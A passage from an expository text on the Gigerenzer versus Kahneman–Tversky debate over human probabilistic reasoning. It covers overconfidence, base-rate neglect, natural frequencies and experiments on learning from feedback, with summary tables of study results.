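The overconfidence disappeared when people estimated how many of their fifty answers were right. Gigerenzer and his colleagues proposed that people use different knowledge for this estimate than for judging their confidence in a single answer. To compare two cities, people look for a clue, such as whether one of them is a capital, and their confidence depends on how reliable they think the clue is. To estimate how many of the fifty they got right, they think of how they usually do on such tests.

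Kahneman and Tversky accepted the result. In 1979 they had distinguished between an "inside view" of the particular case and an "outside view" of it as one of many, and had said that people rely too much on the inside view. The disagreement was over whether the high confidence is a mistake. Gigerenzer argued that confidence in one answer cannot be meaningfully compared with the share of correct answers in a long run. Vranas replied that researchers look at many answers rather than one. They collect all the answers that people were 90% sure of and count how many were right. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of a surgeon who is right only 75% of the time when she is 99% sure that a patient will recover fully, which both she and her patients would want to know.

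The experiment also creates a difficulty for Gigerenzer. If a person's degrees of confidence are probabilities, their sum is the number of right answers the person should expect. An average confidence of 67% over fifty questions implies between 33 and 34 right answers, but the same people estimated about 26. That estimate was accurate but inconsistent with their confidence in the individual answers, so in Bayesian terms it shows that their confidence was wrong.

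A separate criticism of this research has held up better. Experimenters usually chose the questions, and some were misleading. For example, people asked whether Rome or New York is further south tend to wrongly say Rome, because it is warmer. A test full of such pairs makes people look overconfident even if the clues they rely on usually work. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) analysed 130 studies and, as Gigerenzer reports, found no overconfidence across the 35 that drew their questions at random. Vranas answered that a surgeon who is too sure of herself only in deceptive cases is still too sure in those cases. That is true, but a test made up of such cases cannot measure how often people are overconfident in general.

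### Drawing the descriptions from an urn

Gigerenzer had a similar complaint about the engineer–lawyer study. The base rate matters only if someone picked the descriptions at random, and Kahneman and Tversky had made them up. They told people the choice was random, but Gigerenzer doubted that one word in the instructions was enough. On television programmes where a panel guesses a guest's profession, the producers choose the guests, so a panellist who started from national employment figures would do badly.

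With Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank, Gigerenzer repeated the study in 1988 and let people draw the descriptions from an urn. Their judgements were closer to Bayes' rule than to base-rate neglect. When other participants only read that the choice was random, they neglected the base rate, though less than participants in the original study had.

Gigerenzer also found a pattern in the conflicting results for Dick, whose description gives no clue to his profession. If people relied fully on the base rates, their estimates would differ by 40 points between the two versions of the study. In the experiments he collected, the gap ranged from 0 to 37 points and was largest when people read about Dick first. People who had already read about someone like Jack seemed to keep looking for clues. Representativeness does not predict this effect of order, because Dick resembles an engineer to the same degree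 whenever he appears.

Kahneman and Tversky replied that random sampling did not always eliminate base-rate neglect. By then they also accepted that people underweight stated base rates but do not ignore them, so the two sides nearly agreed on the facts. Gigerenzer had shown that the original experiment exaggerated the neglect, but he also exaggerated when he used the word "disappear".

Gigerenzer used the same argument to defend doctors. In 1978, researchers asked 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. Almost half said that a person who tests positive has a 95% chance of being ill, and only 18% gave the expected answer, 2%. Gigerenzer pointed out that patients usually see a doctor because they have symptoms, so they are not a random sample of the population. A doctor who ignores the base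 rate and starts from even odds will arrive at 95%. But the researchers had told the respondents to assume that they knew nothing about the person's symptoms or signs, which makes even odds hard to justify.

### Does "representativeness" explain anything?

Apart from these arguments about norms, Gigerenzer objected to the heuristics themselves. He complained that "representativeness" names no mental process. When people neglect base rates, they judge whether Jack is an engineer by how well the description fits one. He argued that saying they do this because they use representativeness only restates the finding. In 1996 he compared such explanations to that of the doctor in Molière who says that opium makes people sleepy because of its dormitive properties.

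He also thought the list of heuristics could explain any result. If people give the base rate too little weight, a researcher can attribute this to representativeness. If they give it too much, the researcher can say they anchored on the base rate and adjusted too little. The theory doesn't specify in advance which heuristic people will use.

Kahneman and Tversky replied that representativeness "can be assessed experimentally" and so needs no definition in advance. They had assessed it this way in the Tom W. study, where one group ranked by similarity and another by likelihood. The two rankings could have differed, but they matched almost perfectly. This answers the charge of circularity, because the researchers measured resemblance separately from the judgements it was meant to explain.

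It does not answer the complaint that the theory fails to specify when people will judge by resemblance. The theory did not predict that people would use the base rate if they read about Dick first. Kahneman and Tversky did expect counting to reduce conjunction errors, but that prediction came from their separate idea about seeing one group inside another, not from representativeness. Collins, who mostly sides with Kahneman and Tversky, thinks Gigerenzer's argument is strongest here. According to Gigerenzer, Tversky said in the discussion after the 1990 talk at Stanford that he had no theory, only empirical generalizations, and therefore could not be refuted. If he did say so, he conceded the point. The generalizations can still be true, and they have predicted new errors, such as the one in the experiment with separate groups.

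### Is the quarrel mostly rhetoric?

Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002), the three philosophers who named the "rationality wars", thought that most of the disagreement would vanish if both sides dropped their rhetoric. In *Ending the Rationality Wars*, they reduced the heuristics-and-biases programme to two central claims, that people's judgements about probability regularly depart from proper norms in many problems, and that reliance on heuristics explains many of these departures. They treated a third claim, that untrained people have only faulty heuristics to reason with, as rhetoric. Kahneman and Tversky had sometimes written as if they believed it, but in 1983 they said that using heuristics "does not preclude the use of other procedures".

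On the other side, Samuels and colleagues placed Gigerenzer with the evolutionary psychologists, who hold that natural selection gave the mind many specialized mechanisms, some of which handle probability well when the information comes in a suitable form. Both positions can be true, because people could reason well about counts of women and badly about percentages, and the Linda experiments suggest something like this.

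Their reading fits the facts about wording quite well. By 1996 Kahneman and Tversky accepted that stating problems in frequencies often reduces errors, and Gigerenzer accepted that people can also misjudge frequencies. He complained that Kahneman and Tversky had attributed to him the view that using frequencies always eliminates the errors, though the title of his 1991 article had encouraged that interpretation.

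But the exchange also supports Gigerenzer, who rejects their diagnosis because he thinks the dispute is about norms. Both sides accepted that people can be 67% confident on average and then expect about half of their answers to be right, but Kahneman and Tversky saw this as a bias and Gigerenzer did not. Both sides also agreed about what the separate groups had said about Linda, but only Kahneman and Tversky thought it was evidence of faulty reasoning. More experiments of the same kind would not settle whether these responses are errors.

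Gigerenzer judges a way of reasoning by whether it succeeds in the world. He, Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig reported in 2016 that they had searched more than a thousand articles on violations of consistency rules, including the conjunction rule, and found no evidence that the violations had lost people money, harmed their health or shortened their lives. This somewhat weakens the argument that incoherent beliefs lead to sure losses, since such losses seem hard to find outside philosophy. But it is weak evidence that incoherence is harmless, because an experiment that ends when someone fills in a questionnaire cannot show how their mistakes affect them later.

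Kahneman gave the dispute little space in his 2011 bestseller, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Collins reports in *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind* that Gigerenzer's name appears in only five of the book's notes, one of them substantive, and never in the main text.

If one side uses "rational" to mean following probability theory and the other uses it to mean succeeding in a particular environment, they can judge the same answer differently and both be right. But the two standards do not always conflict. When a doctor knows how common breast cancer is among women being screened and how often the test is wrong, Gigerenzer accepts the same answer as Kahneman and Tversky. A doctor who tells a woman with a positive mammogram that she has a 75% chance of cancer, when the figure is about 8%, is wrong by either standard.

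## Why do people solve the problem more often when it is put in frequencies?

Frequencies make the mammography problem easier because they leave less arithmetic to do and show which women belong to which group. Hardly anyone now disputes that people do better with frequencies, but psychologists have argued since the 1990s about why, and in particular about whether the improvement shows that the human mind evolved to work with counts.

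### From percentages to women

In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's version, 10 out of every 1,000 women who take part in screening have breast cancer. Of these 10, 8 have a positive mammogram. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also have a positive mammogram. How many of the women with a positive mammogram have cancer?

| | Cancer | No cancer | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mammogram | 8 | 95 | 103 |
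| Negative mammogram | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| All women | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The answer is 8 out of 103, or 7.8%. Someone who starts from the percentages has to subtract 1% from 100% to find the share of healthy women, multiply twice, add the two products and divide. Someone who starts from the counts only has to add 8 and 95. Even the division is optional, because the question asks for an answer in the form "__ out of __". Whoever wrote the problem has already done the multiplications. For example, the 8 is 80% of 1% of 1,000.

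Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that experience helps people in the same way in ordinary life. They imagine an old doctor in a society without writing, who has seen 1,000 people in her lifetime. Ten had a new and severe disease, and 8 of those had a certain symptom, as did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, the doctor needs to remember only the 8 and the 95. She can forget how common the disease is, because if it had been rarer she would have seen fewer than 8 people with both the disease and the symptom. Neglecting the base rate is therefore "perfectly rational" for someone who counts cases as they come, a process Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call natural sampling.

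Other counts do not have this property. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 women with cancer and 1,000 without, and finds 800 positive mammograms in the first group and 96 in the second. Adding them up as before gives 800 out of 896, or 89%. That would be correct if half of all women had cancer, but the researcher chose the size of the groups, so the counts do not reflect how rare cancer is. Normalised frequencies, such as "80 out of 100" and "9.6 out of 100", have the same problem because they put both groups on the same scale, which removes the base rate. To get the right answer, the reader has to multiply the base rate back in, as with percentages.

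Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) explained in *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning* that they had switched to the term "natural frequencies" because many readers took their earlier term, "frequency formats", to mean frequencies of any kind.

The psychologists Charles Lewis and Gideon Keren pointed out that natural frequencies describe only a single population, whereas a doctor who knows a test's sensitivity and false-positive rate can apply them to a new group of patients by changing only the base rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage answered that the test's accuracy often changes along with the base rate. For example, mammograms miss a larger share of cancers in younger women, who are also less likely to have cancer. That is a good reason to be careful when applying the percentages to a new group, but anyone who has only the counts for 1,000 women aged 40 still has to work out new counts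 for women aged 60.

### What sixty students wrote down

To test their idea, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage recruited 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. The students attempted 15 problems, including the mammography and cab problems, twice each, a week apart and in different versions. Two versions gave the usual three figures (the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate), one as probabilities and the other as natural frequencies. Two shorter versions gave only how many people test positive and how many both test positive and have the disease.

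The students wrote down their working. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted an answer as Bayesian only if it was correct, allowing for rounding to a full percentage point, and the working showed a Bayesian calculation or a sound shortcut. They did forgive slips in the final division. Their scoring was still stricter than in most earlier studies, which looked only at the answer.

| Figures given | Bayesian with probabilities | Bayesian with natural frequencies |
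|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 46% |
| Two | 28% | 50% |

On all 15 problems, the version with three probabilities produced the fewest Bayesian answers. The short version helped a good deal with probabilities but hardly at all with frequencies, as one would expect if the number of steps matters. It removes both multiplications when the problem uses probabilities, but only the addition when it uses frequencies.

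A smaller study gave 15 students at the University of Konstanz problems that stated either the chance that one woman has cancer or the percentage of women who have it. Students gave Bayesian answers to 66 of 540 problems with single-case probabilities and to 60 of 540 with percentages of a group. Describing a group made no difference as long as the figures were normalised, although Gigerenzer had objected that a probability means little when it refers to one person. The test was incomplete because the final question still asked about a single case.

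The students' working also showed how they went wrong. The table covers the versions with three figures and shows the answer each method gives to the mammography problem. The remaining answers, 44% for the probability versions and 33% for the frequency versions, came from rarer methods or from working that nobody could identify.

| Method | Answer it gives | Share with probabilities | Share with frequencies |
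|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 7.8% | 16% | 46% |
| Give the sensitivity, sometimes slightly adjusted | about 80% | 23% | 12% |
| Multiply the base rate by the sensitivity and stop | 0.8% | 9% | 4% |
| Subtract the false-positive rate from the sensitivity | 70.4% | 7% | 1% |
| Give the base rate | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Two of these methods ignore the base rate. They give answers of 80% and 70%, and 95 of Eddy's 100 physicians gave estimates in that range. Students who multiplied the base rate by the sensitivity used the base rate but forgot the healthy women who test positive, so their answer was far too low. This was the most common wrong method across all four versions, at 14% of answers, so "base-rate neglect" is too narrow a name for what people get wrong.

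The Konstanz students also had no favourite wrong method. They saw each problem in three versions, and a student used the same method for all three in only 16 of 360 cases. Their answers to the same problem differed by 40 percentage points on average. This looks more like trial and error than a fixed mental shortcut. A few participants found their own way to the right answer. In a problem about German measles, one drew a bar for all the children, cut off a piece for the base rate, trimmed both pieces according to the other two figures, and compared what was left.

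Similar methods turn up in much larger samples. Woike and colleagues analysed more than 10,000 answers and found that six rules, including Bayes' rule, accounted for about 64% of the answers to problems stated in probabilities. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) review this work in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. They caution that people who gave the Bayesian answer reported using all three figures, but this does not establish that they combined them as the formula does.

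### Did the mind evolve to count?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage began with an evolutionary argument. People and animals learned how often things happen by observing cases one at a time, and percentages became common only in the 19th century. Bumblebees, ducks and rats respond accurately to changes in how often they find food. If the mind has a method for Bayesian reasoning, it should therefore work with counts, and testing it with percentages is like testing a pocket calculator by entering binary numbers.

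In 1996 the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further and proposed that some of our reasoning mechanisms are "designed to take frequency information as input and produce frequencies as output". They took the disease problem that most respondents at Harvard Medical School had got wrong and wrote about a dozen versions of it, converting one part after another into frequencies. The more parts they converted, the more people solved it. When they gave the information in frequencies but asked for the probability of a single event, or the reverse, the benefit fell by roughly half.

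According to the rival nested-sets account, frequencies help because they show which groups lie inside which. The 8 women are part of both the 10 with cancer, who are part of the 1,000, and the 103 with positive mammograms. Tversky and Kahneman had used this idea in 1983 to explain why people made fewer mistakes when they counted, and Barbey and Sloman (2007), in *Base-rate respect*, defended it as a general explanation. The account implies that people need no evolved ability to handle frequencies. It also implies that any wording or picture that shows how the groups nest should help, and that frequencies should not help if they hide this.

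Natural frequencies are counts, and they also show the groups, so researchers cannot tell which of the two accounts is right by comparing natural frequencies with ordinary percentages. They have had to test the two features separately.

Lewis and Keren found that people did better with natural frequencies than with normalised ones, which do not show the groups. They concluded that the benefit came from "joint statements", such as how many women both have cancer and test positive, and not from frequencies as such. In their 1999 reply, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage said that they had never expected normalised frequencies to help. They also pointed out that joint statements can be made in probabilities, which they had tested in Salzburg. The short version with probabilities told students that 10.3% of women test positive and that 0.8% have cancer and test positive. Students gave Bayesian answers 28%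 of the time, compared with 50% when the same statements were in frequencies.

So joint statements explain only part of the effect. The rest does not need an evolutionary explanation, since most people who have been to school find 8 out of 103 easier to grasp than 0.8% divided by 10.3%.

Barbara Mellers and Peter McGraw accepted that natural frequencies help people picture the groups, but expected them to help less when none of the events is rare. In their experiment, frequencies had almost no advantage when the base rate was 15%, as in the cab problem. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage went back to their 15 problems, whose base rates ran from 0.005% to 80%. Four of them involved only common events, and among those four the advantage nearly disappeared only in the cab problem. They admitted they did not know what was special about it.

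Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez (2001) tried the opposite approach, showing the groups but describing one person's "chances" instead of frequencies. The mammography problem would then say that a woman has 10 chances in 1,000 of having cancer, and that 8 of these 10 chances go with a positive mammogram. The numbers are nested in the same way as in the frequency version, and people did well on problems written this way. They also did better when the question made them work out both the chances of a positive test and how many of those chances go with the disease. Jonathan Evans and colleagues had argued in 2000 that clear relations between groups could help without frequencies.

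These results count against the idea that people need frequencies as input, though not decisively. A reader can easily think of 10 chances in 1,000 as 10 cases in 1,000, and the psychologist Gary Brase has reported that people do better when they interpret these ambiguous numbers as frequencies.

Experiments with percentages gave conflicting results at first. In 2000, Laura Macchi found no advantage for natural frequencies when she made clear which group each percentage referred to. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, tested this again with more participants and easy numbers, such as 80% of 10%. With equally clear wording, 22.7% of people answered correctly with natural frequencies and 4.3% with percentages, so making the groups clear is evidently not enough when readers still have to multiply. Sirota and colleagues suspect that Macchi's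 readers converted the problem into natural frequencies themselves, because she had given the base rate as a count.

If people have an evolved ability to count objects, then diagrams with realistic little figures should help them more than diagrams with abstract symbols. According to Fenwick and colleagues, an experiment that varied how realistic the symbols were, while keeping the diagram the same, found no sign of this. The diagrams helped only when they clarified a relation between groups that the text had left unclear.

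People even answer some questions better with probabilities. Stegmüller and colleagues (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, asked how probable it is that a woman both has cancer and tests positive. Probabilities produced more correct answers than natural frequencies in three of the five ways of presenting the information, which included tables and diagrams. A table of probabilities already has the answer in one of its cells, whereas with a table of counts the reader has to find two numbers and combine them. The number of steps therefore predicts this result, while a general preference for counts does not.

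Differences between people provide a further test. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer (2014), in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, reasoned that general thinking skills should matter little if an evolved mechanism processes natural frequencies automatically, but should matter if people have to work out how the groups fit together. Those skills do matter, since people with better working memory, and people more inclined to check their first thought, solve more problems even in natural frequencies. Brase replies that such people are better at turning the text into a form the evolved mechanism can use. That may be so, but it makes the evolutionary account very hard to refute, because it can explain both automatic success and success through effort.

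The nested-sets account has also been criticized. Barbey and Sloman tied it to a theory that people have two systems of thinking, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. They held that making the groups clear prompts people to use the slow system and apply simple rules about sets. Newell and Hayes (2007) found the case for nested sets persuasive but thought the part about two systems was underspecified. In their reply to critics, Barbey and Sloman acknowledged that people generally agreed that making the groups clear reduces base-rate neglect, but agreed much less that this requires two systems.

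By then the two sides had moved close together. Supporters of the evolutionary account said that clear groups and easier sums had been part of their theory from the start, and the 1995 paper does derive its predictions, which held up well, from the number and kind of calculations. Evolution may still explain why small whole numbers are easy to think about, but none of these results requires that explanation. The experiments also test it only indirectly, because they gave people written summaries, such as "95 out of 990 healthy women test positive", while our ancestors met cases one at a time.

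### How large is the effect?

*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) presented a meta-analysis of about twenty years of such studies, published in full in 2017. On average, about 4% of people solved the problems when given probabilities and about 24% when given natural frequencies. Adding a picture or diagram raised these figures to 26% and 47%. A picture or diagram alone therefore helped about as much as natural frequencies alone, and the two together helped most.

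Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students in Salzburg did much better than the average on both kinds of problem. Mellers and McGraw, whose own students solved fewer than half as many, suggested that practice might be the reason, since each Salzburg student had worked through 30 problems. But Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that their students had done slightly better on the first problem than on the rest, and thought that differences in mathematical education were a more promising explanation.

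In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, Gigerenzer concluded that the literature as a whole does not support the claim that people generally fail to reason by Bayes' rule. The meta-analysis supports part of this conclusion, because people's success depends heavily on how the information is presented, and a 4% success rate with probabilities is a poor guide to what they can do with natural frequencies. But if roughly three-quarters of people still fail with natural frequencies, failure remains the usual result on these problems.

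### Why most people still fail

Some people turn the frequencies back into probabilities. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg two problems, one about heroin addiction and one about drunk driving. Each student had one problem in probabilities and the other in natural frequencies. The frequency question asked for a "proportion", so that students could answer with a frequency or a probability, and they had to write down their calculations.

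In 49% of the problems with natural frequencies, students calculated with probabilities anyway. Only 18% of the solutions to problems in probabilities went the other way. The choice made a large difference:

| Information given as | Correct when calculating with frequencies | Correct when calculating with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 61% | 9% |
| Probabilities | 53% | 13% |

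The students chose their own method, but one comparison suggests that the better ones did not just prefer frequencies. Students training to teach mathematics in academic secondary schools gave correct answers 50% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, but were no more likely to calculate with frequencies. Most of the participants were studying to become mathematics teachers of some kind, and Weber and colleagues suspect that such students think probability problems require probabilities, or doubt that counting people is proper mathematics. Some wrote probabilities onto the branches of a tree diagram that already showed the counts. People without this training may switch to probabilities less often, so this habit probably explains only some of the failures elsewhere.

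How much frequencies help also depends on a person's skill with numbers. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave a questionnaire to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who scored high on numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. This limits how much a change of format can help, since the people who most need it benefit least. But difficulty with numbers doesn't always prevent people from solving the problem. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study in which most fourth-grade children found the exact answer when rows of icons accompanied the natural frequencies, as did most of the children with dyscalculia, a specific difficulty with numbers.

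The addition is easy for university students. But Johnson and Tubau (2015) note in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* that many people are unable or unwilling to do even simple sums when a problem requires them. They cite *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* (Ayal and Beyth-Marom, 2014), which reported that success dropped sharply when a problem needed more than one operation, even if each was simple. People also did better when the question was in the same form as the information.

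Readers may also fail to see which numbers to add. Sirota and colleagues studied this in seven experiments with 4,909 British adults, most of them not students. In one problem, about a screening test for Down syndrome in pregnancy, 15 of every 10,000 pregnant women carry a child with the condition. Of these 15, 12 test positive, as do 799 of the other 9,985 women. The usual wording introduces the 799 with a long sentence about what may still happen when the child does not have Down syndrome. Sirota and colleagues replaced that sentence with a shorter one that began "In addition to those 12 women", and reordered the question to match the answer blanks.

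In the first experiment to use this problem, the share of correct answers rose from 1.5% to 27.6%. Across the seven experiments, between 1% and 4% of people given natural frequencies answered correctly with the usual wording, and between about 10% and 28% with the clearer wording. With the usual wording, natural frequencies did not reliably lead to more correct answers than probabilities. In one experiment, 1.0% of people solved the problem with natural frequencies and 3.4% with probabilities, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Earlier comparisons between the two formats may therefore have also measured differences in wording.

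Sirota and colleagues also gave 849 of these people just the arithmetic, asking for "12 out of (12 + 799)". Of these, 87% answered correctly, although only 10% had solved the same problem in words. So bad arithmetic can explain few of the failures. The most common mistake, made by 181 people (about a fifth), was to answer "15 out of 10,000", which is the base rate. In the famous problems with percentages, people made the opposite mistake and paid too little attention to the base rate.

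Other changes to the text have had mixed results. Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum reported in 2007 that correct answers to the mammography problem rose from 16% to 42% when the text explained that harmless cysts can cause a positive mammogram. Brett Hayes and colleagues later found that such explanations sometimes made errors smaller but did not reliably lead to correct answers. In one of Sirota and colleagues' experiments, the success rate was 3.5% with a similar explanation and 1.9% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

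Fenwick and colleagues think researchers have spent too much effort comparing formats and too little studying the people who succeed. A small minority solve the problem in percentages without help, and hardly anyone has examined how they do it. They may use the formula, imagine a crowd of women, or know a shortcut. One shortcut is to divide the base rate by the false-positive rate, which gives nearly the right answer when a disease is rare and the test seldom misses it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's example is an HIV test with a base rate of 0.2%, a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The shortcut gives a 10% chance of infection after a positive test, and Bayes' rule gives 9%.

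## Do experience and feedback make people more Bayesian?

Experience brings people closer to Bayes' rule when they see many cases and learn how each one turned out. It helps much less when they start with a wrong answer they trust. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's imagined doctor, who has no books and learns only by counting cases, has no such answer to unlearn. Real people in roughly her position often come close to the right answer, but they do worse on questions they have not practised.

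### From practice rounds to written problems

The experiments of the 1960s usually gave people a chance to learn. Participants could practise, see the evidence piece by piece and adjust their answers in response to feedback, according to an article published by the Association for Psychological Science. Gigerenzer says the experimenters also used real random devices. Edwards had trained in psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli. Participants in psychophysics experiments typically judge a long series of sights or sounds, and Edwards ran his own experiments in much the same way. Kahneman and Tversky mostly gave people a short written description and no feedback.

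Lejarraga and Hertwig traced this change through 604 experiments on four topics: Bayesian reasoning, the probability of combined events (as in the Linda problem), framing (how the wording of options affects choices) and anchoring (how a starting number affects estimates). After 1974, most of the experiments used written descriptions. Lejarraga and Hertwig argue that psychologists came to think much less of people's statistical abilities partly because experimenters had stopped letting people learn.

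The change of method is well documented, but it cannot explain the whole change of opinion. Edwards's participants had practice and still revised their beliefs too little. Kahneman and Tversky also changed the question. Edwards could not have found base-rate neglect, because the urns in his experiments were equally probable.

Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, argue that people reason differently about figures they read and figures they learn from experience, such as by drawing samples one at a time or making repeated judgements. Earlier research found this gap in choices between gambles. They cite Armstrong and Spaniol (2017) among later studies that found it in medical judgements. The Max Planck Society's *Learning from experience to become better intuitive statisticians* reports that adults make fewer errors when they experience statistical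 information directly, for instance in a computer simulation.

Schulze and Hertwig also cite experiments with babies. In one type, an experimenter draws several balls, mostly red, from a closed box and then opens it. Eight-month-olds look longer if the box holds mostly white balls, which suggests surprise, so they seem to expect a sample to resemble the population it came from. But an adult who judged purely by representativeness would expect the same thing. The experiment does not test what adults got wrong in the cab problem, which was weighing a base rate against evidence that pointed the other way.

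### Two diseases and 250 patients

In *From Conditioning to Category Learning*, Gluck and Bower (1988) gave people the kind of experience the imagined doctor has. Nineteen university students saw 250 invented patients on a computer, one at a time. Each patient had one to four symptoms, such as stomach cramps or discoloured gums, and one of two invented diseases. For each patient, the student guessed the disease and then saw the right answer. About 75% of the patients had the common disease and 25% the rare one.

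Afterwards the students estimated what percentage of patients with a particular symptom had each disease. One symptom was three times as common among patients with the rare disease as among the others. Since there were a third as many patients with the rare disease, exactly half of the people with this symptom had the rare disease. The students' average estimate for the rare disease was 67%.

The table gives the chance of the rare disease for each of the four symptoms. The last column shows the answer someone would give if they ignored the base rate completely.

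| Symptom | Correct answer | Average estimate | Ignoring the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 31% | 46% | 57% |
| 3 | 20% | 34% | 43% |
| 4 | 10% | 22% | 25% |

If the students gave the symptoms their full weight, these estimates imply a weight on the base rate (d in Grether's equation) of roughly 0.15 to 0.4.

Kahneman and Tversky cited this experiment in 1996 as evidence that people neglect base rates even when they learn them from cases, writing that the students had judged "with no regard for the base-rate frequencies of the diseases". Gigerenzer objected that Gluck and Bower themselves had described base rates as "not ignored, only underused". Every estimate in the table lies between the correct answer and the one that ignores the base rate, which supports Gigerenzer. But Kahneman and Tversky were right that a large error remained after 250 cases with feedback.

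Gigerenzer also cited the psychologist David Shanks, who repeated and extended the study in 1991 and found "no conclusive evidence" of systematic base-rate neglect in this type of task. But Robert Nosofsky and two colleagues wrote in 1992 that William Estes and others had largely replicated the neglect in tests with a single symptom, and the Psychonomic Society's *#goCRPI*, a post about diagnosis, describes the effect as widely replicated.

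The students did much better at the task they had practised. Over the last 50 patients, the share of times they guessed the rare disease for a given combination of symptoms was on average within about three percentage points of its true probability. For patients with only symptom 1, the true probability was 67%, and the students guessed the rare disease 66% of the time. Their later estimate of 67% for symptom 1 would be correct if they had taken the question to mean patients with that symptom alone, but Gluck and Bower found that this explanation did not fit the other symptoms. For patients with only symptom 4, the students had guessed the rare disease 3% of the time, yet they later estimated 22% for that symptom.

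In *Base-Rate Effects in Category Learning*, Estes, Campbell and colleagues (1989) similarly reported that participants used base rates nearly optimally during learning but substantially neglected them in some of the tests.

Gluck and Bower explained the error with a rule that psychologists had developed to describe conditioning in animals. The learner has a link of some strength between each symptom and the diseases, and predicts the disease by adding up the links for all the symptoms a patient has. When the answer appears, the learner corrects each of those links:

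change in link = learning rate × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

A symptom therefore becomes less strongly linked to a disease when other symptoms also predict that disease. Patients with symptom 1 and the common disease usually had other symptoms too, which weakened the link between symptom 1 and that disease. Patients with symptom 1 and the rare disease had other symptoms less often, so symptom 1 became linked to the rare disease. In a second experiment, with 34 students, Gluck and Bower made symptom 2 a much better sign of the rare disease. Symptom 1 still occurred equally often with each disease, but the average estimate for it fell to 54%, as the rule predicts.

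Someone who counted the patients with symptom 1 separately, as the imagined doctor does, would have answered 50% in both experiments. The students apparently did not keep such counts. Gluck and Bower also describe an experiment by Douglas Medin and Stephen Edelson in which symptoms A and B together indicated a common disease, and A and C together indicated a disease a third as frequent. When a new patient had B and C, most people chose the rarer disease, even though the base rate favored the common one.

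### When knowing the figures gets in the way

The doctor without books has only her cases, but a modern doctor can also look up the base rate and the test's accuracy. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) tested whether such figures help people learn from feedback. They gave 128 undergraduates in Santa Barbara a task with the numbers from the cab problem. In each round, a computer randomly picked and tested one of 100 projects, 15 of which were successes. The test was right 80% of the time. A project that tested positive therefore had a 41% chance of being a success, and one that tested negative had a 4% chance.

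In each of the first 100 rounds, the students stated both probabilities, then saw the test result and whether the project was a success. In the next 100 rounds, they still saw the results but stated their beliefs only every tenth round. A record of all the earlier results stayed on the screen, and more accurate answers gave a better chance of a $25 bonus.

Half the students knew the two figures, 15% and 80%, from the start, and the others had only the results to rely on. Among the informed students, 56% began by answering 80% and 20%, which ignores the base rate, and only about 5% began with the correct answers. Over the 200 rounds, their average estimate after a positive test fell from 64% to 54%. The uninformed students began at 60%, which could only be a guess, and ended at 46%.

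This difference came from the informed students who had begun by ignoring the base rate. The other informed students ended up as close to the correct answers as the uninformed ones, and got there faster. But 13% of all the informed students gave the answers 80% and 20% in both the first and last rounds.

Esponda and colleagues suspected that these students were too confident in their first answers to learn from the results. They ran further versions of the experiment with new participants:

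| Version | Average estimate after a positive test, round 200 |
|---|---|
| Knew the figures | 54% |
| Did not know the figures | 46% |
| Knew the figures, and heard after round 1 if their answers were wrong | 43% |
| Knew the figures, and saw a running table of results | 44% |
| Did not know the figures, and saw a running table | 41% |
| Bayes' rule | 41% |

Telling people once that their answers were wrong almost eliminated the error, even among those who had started by ignoring the base rate. They could evidently learn from the results. The message doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, though, because it also rules out the answer they had given.

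Another version measured how much feedback people wanted. Participants could lock in their answers at any point and have the computer repeat them in the remaining rounds, though this did not let them leave earlier. Only half of the informed participants chose to see more than 20 rounds of results, compared with 94% of the uninformed. Some of the informed had good reason to stop because they could work out the answer from the figures, but others locked in a wrong answer that they could have corrected after seeing more results.

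The running table showed the number and percentage of projects with a positive test that had been successes. The data were the same as before, so participants must have improved because the table did the counting for them, which the imagined doctor has to do in her head.

Esponda and colleagues also estimated how much confidence and inattention each contributed. In their model, a person treats the first answer as if it were worth a certain number of cases, and then averages it with the results they take in:

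later belief = (k × first belief + m × observed share) ÷ (k + m)

Here k is the number of cases the first answer is worth, and m is the number of cases the person takes in. For positive tests, k was 4.2 for informed students and 2.2 for uninformed students. The average student saw 59 positive tests in 200 rounds, but the estimates imply that informed students took in only about 10% of them (roughly 6 cases) and uninformed students about 18% (roughly 11). If the observed share is 41%, the formula gives final beliefs of about 51% for informed students and 44% for uninformed students, close to the actual 54% and 46%. Both confidence and inattention mattered, and inattention mattered more as the rounds went on.

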